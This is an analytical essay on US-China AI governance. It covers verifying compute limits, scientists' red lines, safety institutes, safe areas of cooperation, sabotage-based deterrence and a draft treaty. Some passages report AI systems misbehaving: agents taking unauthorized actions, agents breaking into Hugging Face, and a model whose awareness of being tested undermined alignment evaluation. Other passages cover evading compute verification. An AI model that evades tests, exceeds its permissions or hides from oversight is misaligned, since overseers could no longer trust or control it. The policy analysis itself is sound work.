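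The Soviet biological weapons program is a reason for caution, because its scale stayed secret for well over a decade even though tens of thousands of people worked at Biopreparat. The 1% chances in the calculation are also not really independent, because a government that frightens one employee into silence will frighten the others too. A Chinese engineer who described a secret data center to foreign inspectors could face espionage charges unless Beijing had agreed in advance to protect such reports. An American engineer with a security clearance would also be at risk.

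### Ways around a limit on training

Better algorithms are the most serious long-term threat to a compute limit. Parshall uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability has recently fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 1.2 × 10²⁴ in four. The number of H100s needed to train it in 100 days would fall from 29,000 to 3,200 and then to about 360, far too few to detect by satellite. A fixed limit would gradually stop restricting dangerous models, and lowering it to keep up would make compliance steadily harder to check.

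The agreement could slow this process by also restricting research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes this in a draft for a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft sets a much lower limit, 10²⁴ operations, and requires monitoring of any cluster of more than 16 H100s. Parshall assumes that under such a regime algorithms would improve by 50% a year instead of 200%, so the compute needed would fall about fivefold in four years rather than eightyfold.

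Checking a ban on research is much harder than counting chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to do it and acknowledges that its proposals could also help people evade such checks. Researchers usually need chips to test whether a new method works at scale, so limits on computing would slow them somewhat, but an idea leaves no trace that an inspector could measure. If algorithms keep improving at the recent rate, a compute limit would probably gain a few years.

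A government that stole a rival's model would gain its abilities without training anything, so registries and power meters would show full compliance. No method described here can prove that a country doesn't have a copy. However, inspectors could check whether developers of closed models protect them properly, for example by confirming during visits that a data center follows agreed security rules.

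A developer can also get much better results from a model after training by letting it reason for longer or produce many answers and choose the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that this sometimes takes as much computing as a small training run. It finds that specialists increasingly see training limits as still useful for deciding which models deserve attention, but not sufficient alone. Scher and colleagues' draft includes a separate limit of 10²³ operations on further training of a finished model.

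An agreement could go further and count all the work a large data center does. Heavy use of a model needs many chips for as long as it lasts, so it can be as visible as training. But inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary commercial services, where customers' private data passes through the same machines. The work would also be harder to classify, since much of modern training involves a model attempting problems and learning from its answers. A good part of that probably has a power-use pattern similar to normal use.

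### How ready the tools are

Nobody has yet verified a frontier training run by an operator determined to cheat. The trials of 2026 mostly involved single chips or small models, and several tested only one part of a system that would need all its parts to work. Harack and colleagues nevertheless thought that rules for data centers could become checkable within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but warned that operators could probably get around the chip-based and sensor-based methods until researchers had made substantial progress.

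That effort has been small so far. IFP reports that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on the technology. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and a good test cluster perhaps tens of millions. These sums are large for a university but small compared with the International Atomic Energy Agency's yearly verification budget. IFP wants the American government and industry to build shared test clusters, then a complete data center designed for verification. It also proposes a contest in which teams make mock agreements and win prizes for breaking them without being detected.

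Some of this work has started. Amodo, a British engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot system that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s. The startup Lucid Computing is running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its failures as well as its successes. Both companies hope to supply this technology, so the published failures will be more informative than the companies' own optimistic claims.

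Scher and Thiergart point out that governments need not wait for better tools, because closer physical access can often replace them. Inspectors who live at a data center and watch its operators can make up for chips that keep no logs. But they would also learn far more about the site, which worsens the transparency-security trade-off. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to be either more intrusive or less reliable than one signed in several years. IFP expects intelligence agencies to do much of the checking if an agreement comes before the technology is ready.

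There is some interest in verification on the Chinese side. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University, argued for it in August after British testers reported 19 unauthorized actions by American AI agents. An IFP report recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures together. The report also recommends tighter chip controls to extend the American lead, so Chinese officials may doubt the motives behind the offer.

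The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with underground nuclear tests. In 1988, each let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion. The two governments then agreed on stronger checks for a treaty they had signed in 1974 but had not ratified, and it entered into force in 1990. The United States and China could run a similar experiment with a few racks of older chips and a harmless model, in which each side tries to hide a training run from the other.

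## Scientific cooperation on AI safety between the two countries

Chinese and American scientists have cooperated on AI safety since before the Bletchley summit. They often meet in unofficial dialogues, called Track II talks, with former officials and company staff. Participants do not speak for their governments, and their agreements do not bind anyone else. This lets them be more specific than diplomats, but it also means governments and companies can ignore what they agree on.

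### What the scientists asked for

Shortly before Bletchley, 25 researchers proposed a much stricter program than the one governments adopted there. Four of them, including Andrew Yao, worked at Chinese universities. Their paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton et al., 2023), asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. By the researchers' estimate, only 1% to 3% of AI publications dealt with the subject. They wanted governments to be ready to license exceptionally capable systems and to halt their development. Developers, like aviation companies, would have to make a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a model's risks are acceptable. Until such rules existed, the researchers wanted companies to make "if-then" commitments, which specify what a developer will do if its model shows a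 particular dangerous ability.

The same month, Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS has held five meetings, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), none of them in the United States. Each produced a joint statement. The table draws on IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* and, for London, on the text in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

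| Meeting | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines for AI, and registration of large training runs |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, safety assurances from developers, research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory safety evaluations, and red lines that outsiders can verify |
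| London, April 2026 | Legal thresholds for testing and delaying models with dangerous cyber abilities |

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five red lines. They rule out any system that can replicate or upgrade itself unless people have expressly agreed to it, and any that can independently carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. No system should unduly increase its own power or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four lines.

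Three of the five lines forbid an ability, not just its use, so a model that could carry out a damaging cyberattack crosses the line even if it never does. Some models have probably crossed it already. The London statement reports that frontier systems can carry out attacks that used to take specialists weeks, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three months later.

To enforce the red lines, the scientists wanted each country to register models and training runs above a set level of compute or capability. A country's access to global markets would depend on an international audit of its AI rules.

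### Whether anyone acted on it

Zhipu is an example of how little signing a safety commitment can change. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the red lines in March 2024, agreeing that developers must convincingly show that their models will not cross them. Two months later, the company joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI joined them later. But none of the three was on METR's list of companies with published safety policies at the end of 2025.

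Concordia AI (2025) reports that 17 Chinese companies endorsed a set of domestic AI safety commitments. The commitments have some official weight because a think tank under China's industry ministry organized them, but they are voluntary.

The Seoul commitments come closest to the if-then commitments that Bengio and colleagues proposed. The scientists deserve little credit for this, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already published similar policies in 2023. No frontier developer or government is known to have adopted the one-third target for safety spending.

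Governments have taken a few steps similar to those the scientists requested. After the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organizers' account in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). China's registration rules still apply to public chatbots, not to large training runs. In the United States, Biden's 2023 executive order came closer to what the scientists wanted, but Trump revoked it.

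IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, called for emergency preparedness. Two years later, Washington and Beijing agreed on the incident channel. The London statement asked for testing before release under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Six weeks later, Trump signed the order that led to a voluntary review of frontier models. In July, the chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) in Shanghai warned that frontier AI could threaten critical infrastructure, which had been the main concern in London. The timing makes some influence possible, but by then officials had many other reasons to worry about cyberattacks.

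The scientists probably have more influence in Beijing than in Washington. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, signed three of the statements, and the participants met senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai. The organizers' accounts of the first four meetings mention no equivalent session with American officials.

### Shared assessments of the science

China also took part in the scientific report that governments had agreed on at Bletchley. Thirty countries, including China and the United States, supported the interim edition in May 2024, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing was one of its writers. The report assesses evidence but doesn't recommend policies.

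*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI, partly to complement the UN's new scientific panel. It lists 29 nations that nominated advisers. According to the personal blog Equitable Futures (*Disappointed But Not Surprised*, 2026), China backed this edition but the United States declined to. The drop from 30 countries to 29 and the American vote against the UN panel that same month are consistent with that account but do not prove it.

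Singapore has hosted a separate effort to agree on which research matters most. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries. A second meeting in May 2026 led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with contributors from 13 countries. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes took part, but no American government agency is listed as a contributor.

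The contributors asked for tests that still work when a model detects them, safeguards that users can't easily strip from open-weight models, and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also wrote that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. If so, stronger incentives to use those methods would help more than further agreement about research.

The consensus in these documents is also narrower than their number suggests, because many of the same people were involved in them. Yao, Zhang, Bengio, Russell and the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan all co-wrote the 2023 paper, signed IDAIS statements and sat on the committee that steered the 2026 Singapore Consensus. They are distinguished and well connected, but their repeated agreement is weak evidence of what other scientists think, and even weaker evidence of what generals or trade officials think.

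### The network of safety institutes

Government AI safety institutes test models and develop better ways to test them. Nine countries and the European Union formed an international network of these institutes in 2024. ChinaTalk's *Where’s China’s AI Safety Institute?* described China as "conspicuously absent" from the network's first meeting, held in San Francisco that November. The Chinese government had not named an official institute, although several bodies linked to it did similar work.

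The China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, debuted at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* describes it as a coalition of universities, AI laboratories and think tanks. The association says its role includes "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with foreign institutes, and its website was at first only in English, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* In July 2025 it met foreign counterparts at Shanghai's annual AI conference, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* described obstacles to turning its ambition into influence.

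China was still not a member of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science when the network met in Seoul in 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (2026) lists the ten members, which include the United States. The network took its current name, which drops the word "safety", in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

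China's absence from the network matters most for joint testing, which members have already tried. Singapore can partly make up for this absence because it belongs to the network and hosts the Consensus meetings, and the head of its safety institute signed the IDAIS statements from Beijing and Venice. Testing methods can therefore reach Chinese researchers without Chinese membership, but only if they are fit to publish, which excludes secret tests.

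### What rivals can safely share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) rates four risks of joint projects in four areas of research. A project could advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere or help a country's rival more than the country itself. It could also expose other sensitive information, such as weak points in a power grid, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

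| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

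Protocols are written procedures or standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They suit cooperation because they mostly record what both sides already know, though governments sometimes bend international standards to favor their own companies. Verification research develops ways to confirm claims about an AI system, usually without improving the system itself. Its main dangers are that developers might have to reveal how their chips work and that a rival might build a way to fake compliance into the verification tools. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people to find flaws in them.

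Bucknall and colleagues consider protocols and verification easier areas for cooperation than evaluations and infrastructure, but they don't advise against the latter two. Evaluations are riskier because a good test of a dangerous ability contains expert knowledge about it. Infrastructure is riskier because a rival could use the shared computers and software for other purposes.

The ratings are the judgments of 22 authors, all of whom worked at Western institutions and two of whom belonged to the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS. Chinese officials or American intelligence officers might therefore rate the same projects quite differently. The 2026 Singapore Consensus cites this paper when it lists risk evaluations among the areas of mutual interest, but does not mention that the paper describes them as one of the harder areas.

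### A worked case: testing models for hacking ability

Bessent named testing models before deployment as one of the topics for the government dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). If the two governments tried to share a test of whether a model can break into computer networks, the test would include practice networks with flaws, instructions that bring out a model's best performance, and a program that scores the results.

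Testing a model on a shared set of hacking exercises wouldn't by itself make the model more capable, but developers could also use the exercises for training, since they now train models partly by having them attempt tasks that a program can score. Bucknall and colleagues mention only the milder problem of developers chasing a high score. Their rating of minimal to moderate looks too low for this test.

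Sharing the instructions that testers give models could help one side more than the other. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which testers found useful and developers later built into some products. American models did far better than Kimi K3 in the British and American test with Chrome, so Moonshot would probably learn more than its American rivals if the testers shared the methods that got those results.

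A realistic exercise would also reveal secret information about which flaws a government knows of and which of its own systems it worries about. The testers could use only flaws that somebody has already fixed, but a model's training data may include descriptions of those.

Finally, running the test together would give each side some access to the other's models and testing software, but Bucknall and colleagues think a rival would have little chance of misusing that access unnoticed.

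The United States and China should therefore keep their hacking exercises to themselves, but they could cooperate on much of the related work, such as a common format for reporting results. The 2026 Singapore Consensus lists what a test report should document, including the version of the system, the task, the methods used to draw out its abilities and the criteria for success. An agreement to use that format would count as a protocol, the safest category of cooperation. Each government could then run its own secret tests, as the London statement recommends, and report the results in the same terms, although neither could be sure that the other's report was honest.

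The two governments could also share methods for dealing with models that detect when they are being tested, as Matt Sheehan suggested at Brookings. When the testing company Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, references to being tested appeared so often in the model's output that Apollo could not draw reliable conclusions about its alignment. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have studied the same problem. Sharing a way to identify this behavior would reveal nothing about hacking or pathogens, so it seems the best place to start cooperating.

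### Does safety research help the rival?

Critics object that safety research often makes AI more capable as well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers and training favors the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI follow human intentions, and it also made chatbots much more useful. Even a technique that adds no new ability can lead an army to use more AI by making systems reliable enough to deploy.

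Supporters of cooperation usually reply that the risk depends on the project, so governments should choose projects that add little capability. A shared definition of an AI incident, for example, would not improve either country's drones. Refusing to cooperate may also protect less than it seems to, because researchers publish much of their work. China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

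An AI accident caused by one rival can hurt everyone. The 2026 Singapore Consensus compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete but share safety information. The comparison understates how hard cooperation is, since neither company fears that the other will use its planes against it.

Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic design of its permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union, because it wanted to reduce the risk that Soviet weapons would go off without orders. The same reasoning supports helping China keep control of its AI agents or stop terrorists from using its models. It doesn't support helping the Chinese military make its targeting systems more reliable, because reliable targeting systems would threaten the United States more than unreliable ones.

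The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons. Some AI safety methods can also be explained without revealing anything important about the model, but others, such as training a model to follow instructions reliably, are part of what makes the model useful.

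## Agreements without China or without the United States

Most of the larger agreements discussed so far need both the United States and China. If one of them refuses, the other can still make rules with willing countries, but what those rules achieve depends on whether the country left out can undo them. For example, a country that fixes the flaws in its hospitals' software is safer whatever its rivals do, while the safety it gains by no longer training larger models lasts only until someone else trains them.

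### Who could go ahead, and with what

An allied bloc of the United States and its partners could agree on tests for dangerous abilities, on how well developers must protect their models' weights from theft, and on who may buy advanced chips. The bloc would control most of the inputs to frontier AI, since only about a tenth of the world's AI compute has gone to China. But it couldn't hold back frontier development for long. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, estimated in 2025 that if American developers paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next developer might need a couple of years.

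The allies would also depend on Washington's goodwill. In 2026 Anthropic extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. The government later lifted the order. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026), calls the episode a reminder that much of the world depends on American whims. Allies have less reason to accept the bloc's rules in exchange for access they could lose overnight.

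A Chinese-led bloc has already begun to form. The founders of WAICO include Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), and Xi has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. China is the only member that builds frontier models, so a WAICO safety rule would in practice amount to China regulating its own developers.

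Countries that call themselves middle powers could form a coalition without the United States or China, though scholars have never agreed on a definition of the term, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes. In September 2026, 21 countries, not including the United States or China, called for stronger oversight of the most powerful AI systems (The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026)). A month later, Tapscott (2026), in *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, supported a proposal for Canada and the European Union to draw up a "Middle Power Charter", and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged Britain to help these countries work together.

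No middle power can match the United States or China on its own, but Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that together they can keep some freedom of choice. Gideon Rachman is more doubtful, writing in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

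Their best asset is the chip supply chain. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and two of the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory are South Korean. Winter-Levy and his co-authors consider this kind of leverage valuable in almost every future they foresee. If the three governments refused to supply any developer that skipped an agreed set of tests, they could hurt American companies as badly as Chinese ones. But refusing American companies would be very hard, because ASML makes its light sources at its factory in San Diego, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defense. The leverage is probably enough to protect their access to AI, but not to impose limits on a superpower.

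The European Union can regulate foreign AI companies without their governments' agreement, because its AI Act applies to those that sell there. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to test them for severe risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or order a model off the market. People elsewhere also benefit when a company offers them the same model it tested for the EU.

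The EU's AI Act presumes that a model falls under its strictest duties if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 50 times that many, while Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored almost as well, took less than half the threshold. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, would therefore escape those duties for that model unless the Commission designated it on other grounds. A company can also keep a model out of the EU market. In 2024 Meta barred people and companies based in the EU from using the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2, citing unpredictable regulation. The Act also exempts military uses, and it would do little to constrain a model that an American or Chinese company used only for its own research.

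### A model that anyone can download

Suppose a Chinese company publishes the weights of a trillion-parameter model that can exploit software flaws as well as the best closed American models could a few months earlier. An allied bloc could forbid companies to offer the model, forbid cloud providers to run it and make download sites remove it. These steps would have some effect, since most people use AI through a service. Italy tried something similar in January 2025, when its data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights.

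A criminal could too, without much equipment. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model would take up 500 gigabytes, which would fit on a single server with eight H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. Even MIRI's draft treaty, which is much stricter than any existing law, would monitor only clusters of more than 16 H100s. A ban would mostly keep the model from people who obey the law, including some who would have used it to protect their own networks.

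The bloc could make better use of its head start of about four months. Members could use the closed models to find flaws in important software and then fix them, though four months is not long for a hospital that rarely updates its computers. To reduce biological risks, members could require companies that make custom DNA to screen their customers, but a customer could still look for a supplier outside the bloc.

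China's government is much better placed to stop such a release, because most of the leading open-weight models come from companies subject to its laws. On this one problem, a strict rule within WAICO would achieve more than one among American allies. But Beijing attracts members partly by promising access to Chinese technology, so withholding its best models would weaken that offer.

Middle powers have mixed interests too. Winter-Levy et al. call the gap between the best systems and the open or cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". When the premium is small, a country that the United States cuts off can switch to a free model, probably a Chinese one, and lose little. A ban on open release would remove that option, and governments that remember June 2026 might well oppose it.

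### Trade, benefits and sanctions

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the usual model for drawing in reluctant countries. Two dozen governments initially signed it. Members stopped buying the chemicals from non-members and later stopped selling to them, so a country that stayed out risked losing suppliers and customers. China and India held back until richer members agreed in 1990 to help pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every other country eventually followed.

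Under an AI agreement modeled on the Montreal Protocol's trade bans, members would sell advanced chips only to each other and buy AI services only from developers that followed the rules. This could work well against a small country, but it would add little pressure on China because Washington already withholds the best chips. Members would have to offer China chips in return for joining, which is closer to the protocol's payments of 1990 than to its trade bans. China could also retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, whereas no country outside the Montreal Protocol had comparable leverage. If the United States stayed out, members would be boycotting the main supplier of the technology they wanted.

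Economic sanctions helped bring Iran to the 2015 nuclear deal, but Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. Sanctions may also be too slow for AI. They usually take years to hurt, while by MIRI's figures 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in its draft treaty, in little more than a day. Controlling who has the chips beforehand therefore matters much more than punishing a violator afterwards.

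### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a way to restrain a rival that has signed no agreement. If one state alone built AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, it might be able to disarm its rivals, so they would try to stop it first. The rivals could begin by covertly sabotaging a training run, then launch open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centers. If every government expects this, none should dare to seek dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

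Governments might come to rely on mutual threats of sabotage without planning to. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that this may be the default, and cites the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program as a precedent. It adds that stability would require each side to see enough of the other's work and be able to disrupt it.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI advances in small steps, none of which obviously justifies a war. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that there is a usable line where AI does AI research with no human involvement. They also think a vague line can still deter. American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a devastating cyberattack without defining what would count as one, and nobody has taken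 down the American power grid. The comparison is limited, because everyone notices a blackout, whereas AI research is becoming automated gradually inside private companies, and Chinese intelligence would have to work out when one of them had crossed the line.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that deterrence would be difficult because governments cannot easily observe a rival's progress toward superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposals, and that they recommend inspections to improve it. This is fair, but a government that has promised to attack on suspicion has one more way to act on a mistake.

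Critics also doubt that anyone would carry out the threat. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, points out that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a 2018 American policy document left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so Beijing might accept the risk of American dominance rather than launch such an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that AI projects are exposed, because data centers are too big and hot to bury easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and the chip supply chain is fragile. They are probably right that a capable state could delay a project, but bombing one would be more dangerous than the past strikes on nuclear sites in Iraq and Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

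Even a credible threat might not deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state that halts its program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so it may as well take the chance. Let V be the value of reaching superintelligence first, q the chance that sabotage succeeds, and C the harm it does beyond ending the program. If a state that halts gets 0, a state that races expects

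(1 − q)V − qC,

and it will halt only if q is greater than V/(V + C). When C is zero, the state races unless sabotage is certain to work. When C is half of V, sabotage has to work more than two times in three. Effective deterrence therefore requires either near-certain sabotage or damage that goes well beyond the project, and the second raises the risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if a rival keeps racing, because the rival must spend money on protection that it would otherwise spend on research.

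Timing is another problem. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies a key assumption, that states can detect some level of progress and interrupt it before anyone builds AI smarter than humans. Its author, David Abecassis, fears the final stage might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years, and nobody has evidence that could settle the question.

The sharpest practical disagreement is over whether to protect data centers from attack. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening them in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became resistant to covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. Mazarr, however, recommends hiding, dispersing and defending AI sites, alongside formal promises not to attack the other side's. He expects superintelligence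 to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would justify a war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also argues for making the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr's approach looks safer in a crisis, but hidden and scattered data centers would make a later limit on training much harder to verify.

### A draft treaty with two founders

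MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues, combines an agreement with a threat of force. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) already contained a draft moratorium that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The MIRI draft is more specific about who would hold power. The United States and China would join first and form an Executive Council, which could later admit other influential states. Only the council could adopt amendments, and only by consensus.

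The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Members could keep using existing models and making chips under supervision. The limit is far below the current frontier in both countries, but the gap is larger for the United States. Epoch AI estimates that training the American model Grok 4 took about 500 times the permitted amount of computation, while training China's Kimi K2 Thinking took about four times. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan gives up the American lead.

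Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them, and members could stop renting them computing power. If a country still seemed to be working toward superintelligence, members would normally try trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, any member could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes. The other members would agree not to retaliate. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to remove or disable its large chip clusters first and could still be attacked afterwards.

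The legal basis for this is weak. A treaty can't impose duties on a state that hasn't accepted it, so the draft relies on the right of self-defense in the UN Charter, but many governments would deny that a training run counts as an attack. Enforcement between the two founders is weaker still. A surprise inspection needs consensus in the council, so unless the suspected state lost its vote, Washington and Beijing could each block an inspection at home, much as Moscow could block a complaint under the Biological Weapons Convention. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the data that inspectors collect. If one of them cheated anyway, the other could respond only with the same threats as under MAIM.

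Scher and colleagues say the political will for their treaty does not exist. They outline a slower route that starts with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. The second stage adds secure communication channels, confidential yearly reports on the most consequential systems and advance notice of large training runs. The United States and China would negotiate limits only after these steps. The incident channel of September 2026 belongs to the second stage, but the two governments have not made the first-stage promise about cyberattacks.

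### Breadth against depth

Whether an agreement needs many members depends on how much harm a single holdout can do. France and China kept testing in the atmosphere after the 1963 test ban, but the treaty still cut radioactive fallout sharply, because each test added only its own share. With open-weight models, a single holdout can undo everyone else's restraint. A swarm of escaped AI agents could also cross borders regardless of which countries had signed. By contrast, a promise to warn each other of accidents, or to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, is useful with only two members.

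Another weak text signed by both China and the United States would add little to the eight they have already accepted. A strong agreement without one of them would still be useful for testing, preventing theft and fixing software, because members benefit even if the outsider does nothing. It would be a poor way to limit the most capable AI, because the country outside the agreement could keep developing it.

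For limits on development, a narrow deal between China and the United States that others join later has the best chance. Two governments can settle terms faster than 28, and these two countries account for nearly all frontier training. Both would still need to want the deal at the same time. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the incentives to join may depend sensitively on the gap between the leading state and the next. If tighter chip controls widened that gap, China might become more interested in a cap while the United States lost interest.

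Other countries might also resent a deal made without them. Rachman called the November meeting of Trump, Xi and Putin "Yalta 2.0", after the 1945 conference where three leaders settled much of Europe's future. At WAICO's launch, Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as Xinhua reported. The Montreal Protocol suggests that latecomers would ask for extra time, a share of the benefits and, in the end, the same rules for everyone. Washington and Beijing couldn't put off that bargain for long, because a limit that bound only the two of them would start to fail within a couple of years if Scher and colleagues are right about how far behind everyone else is.
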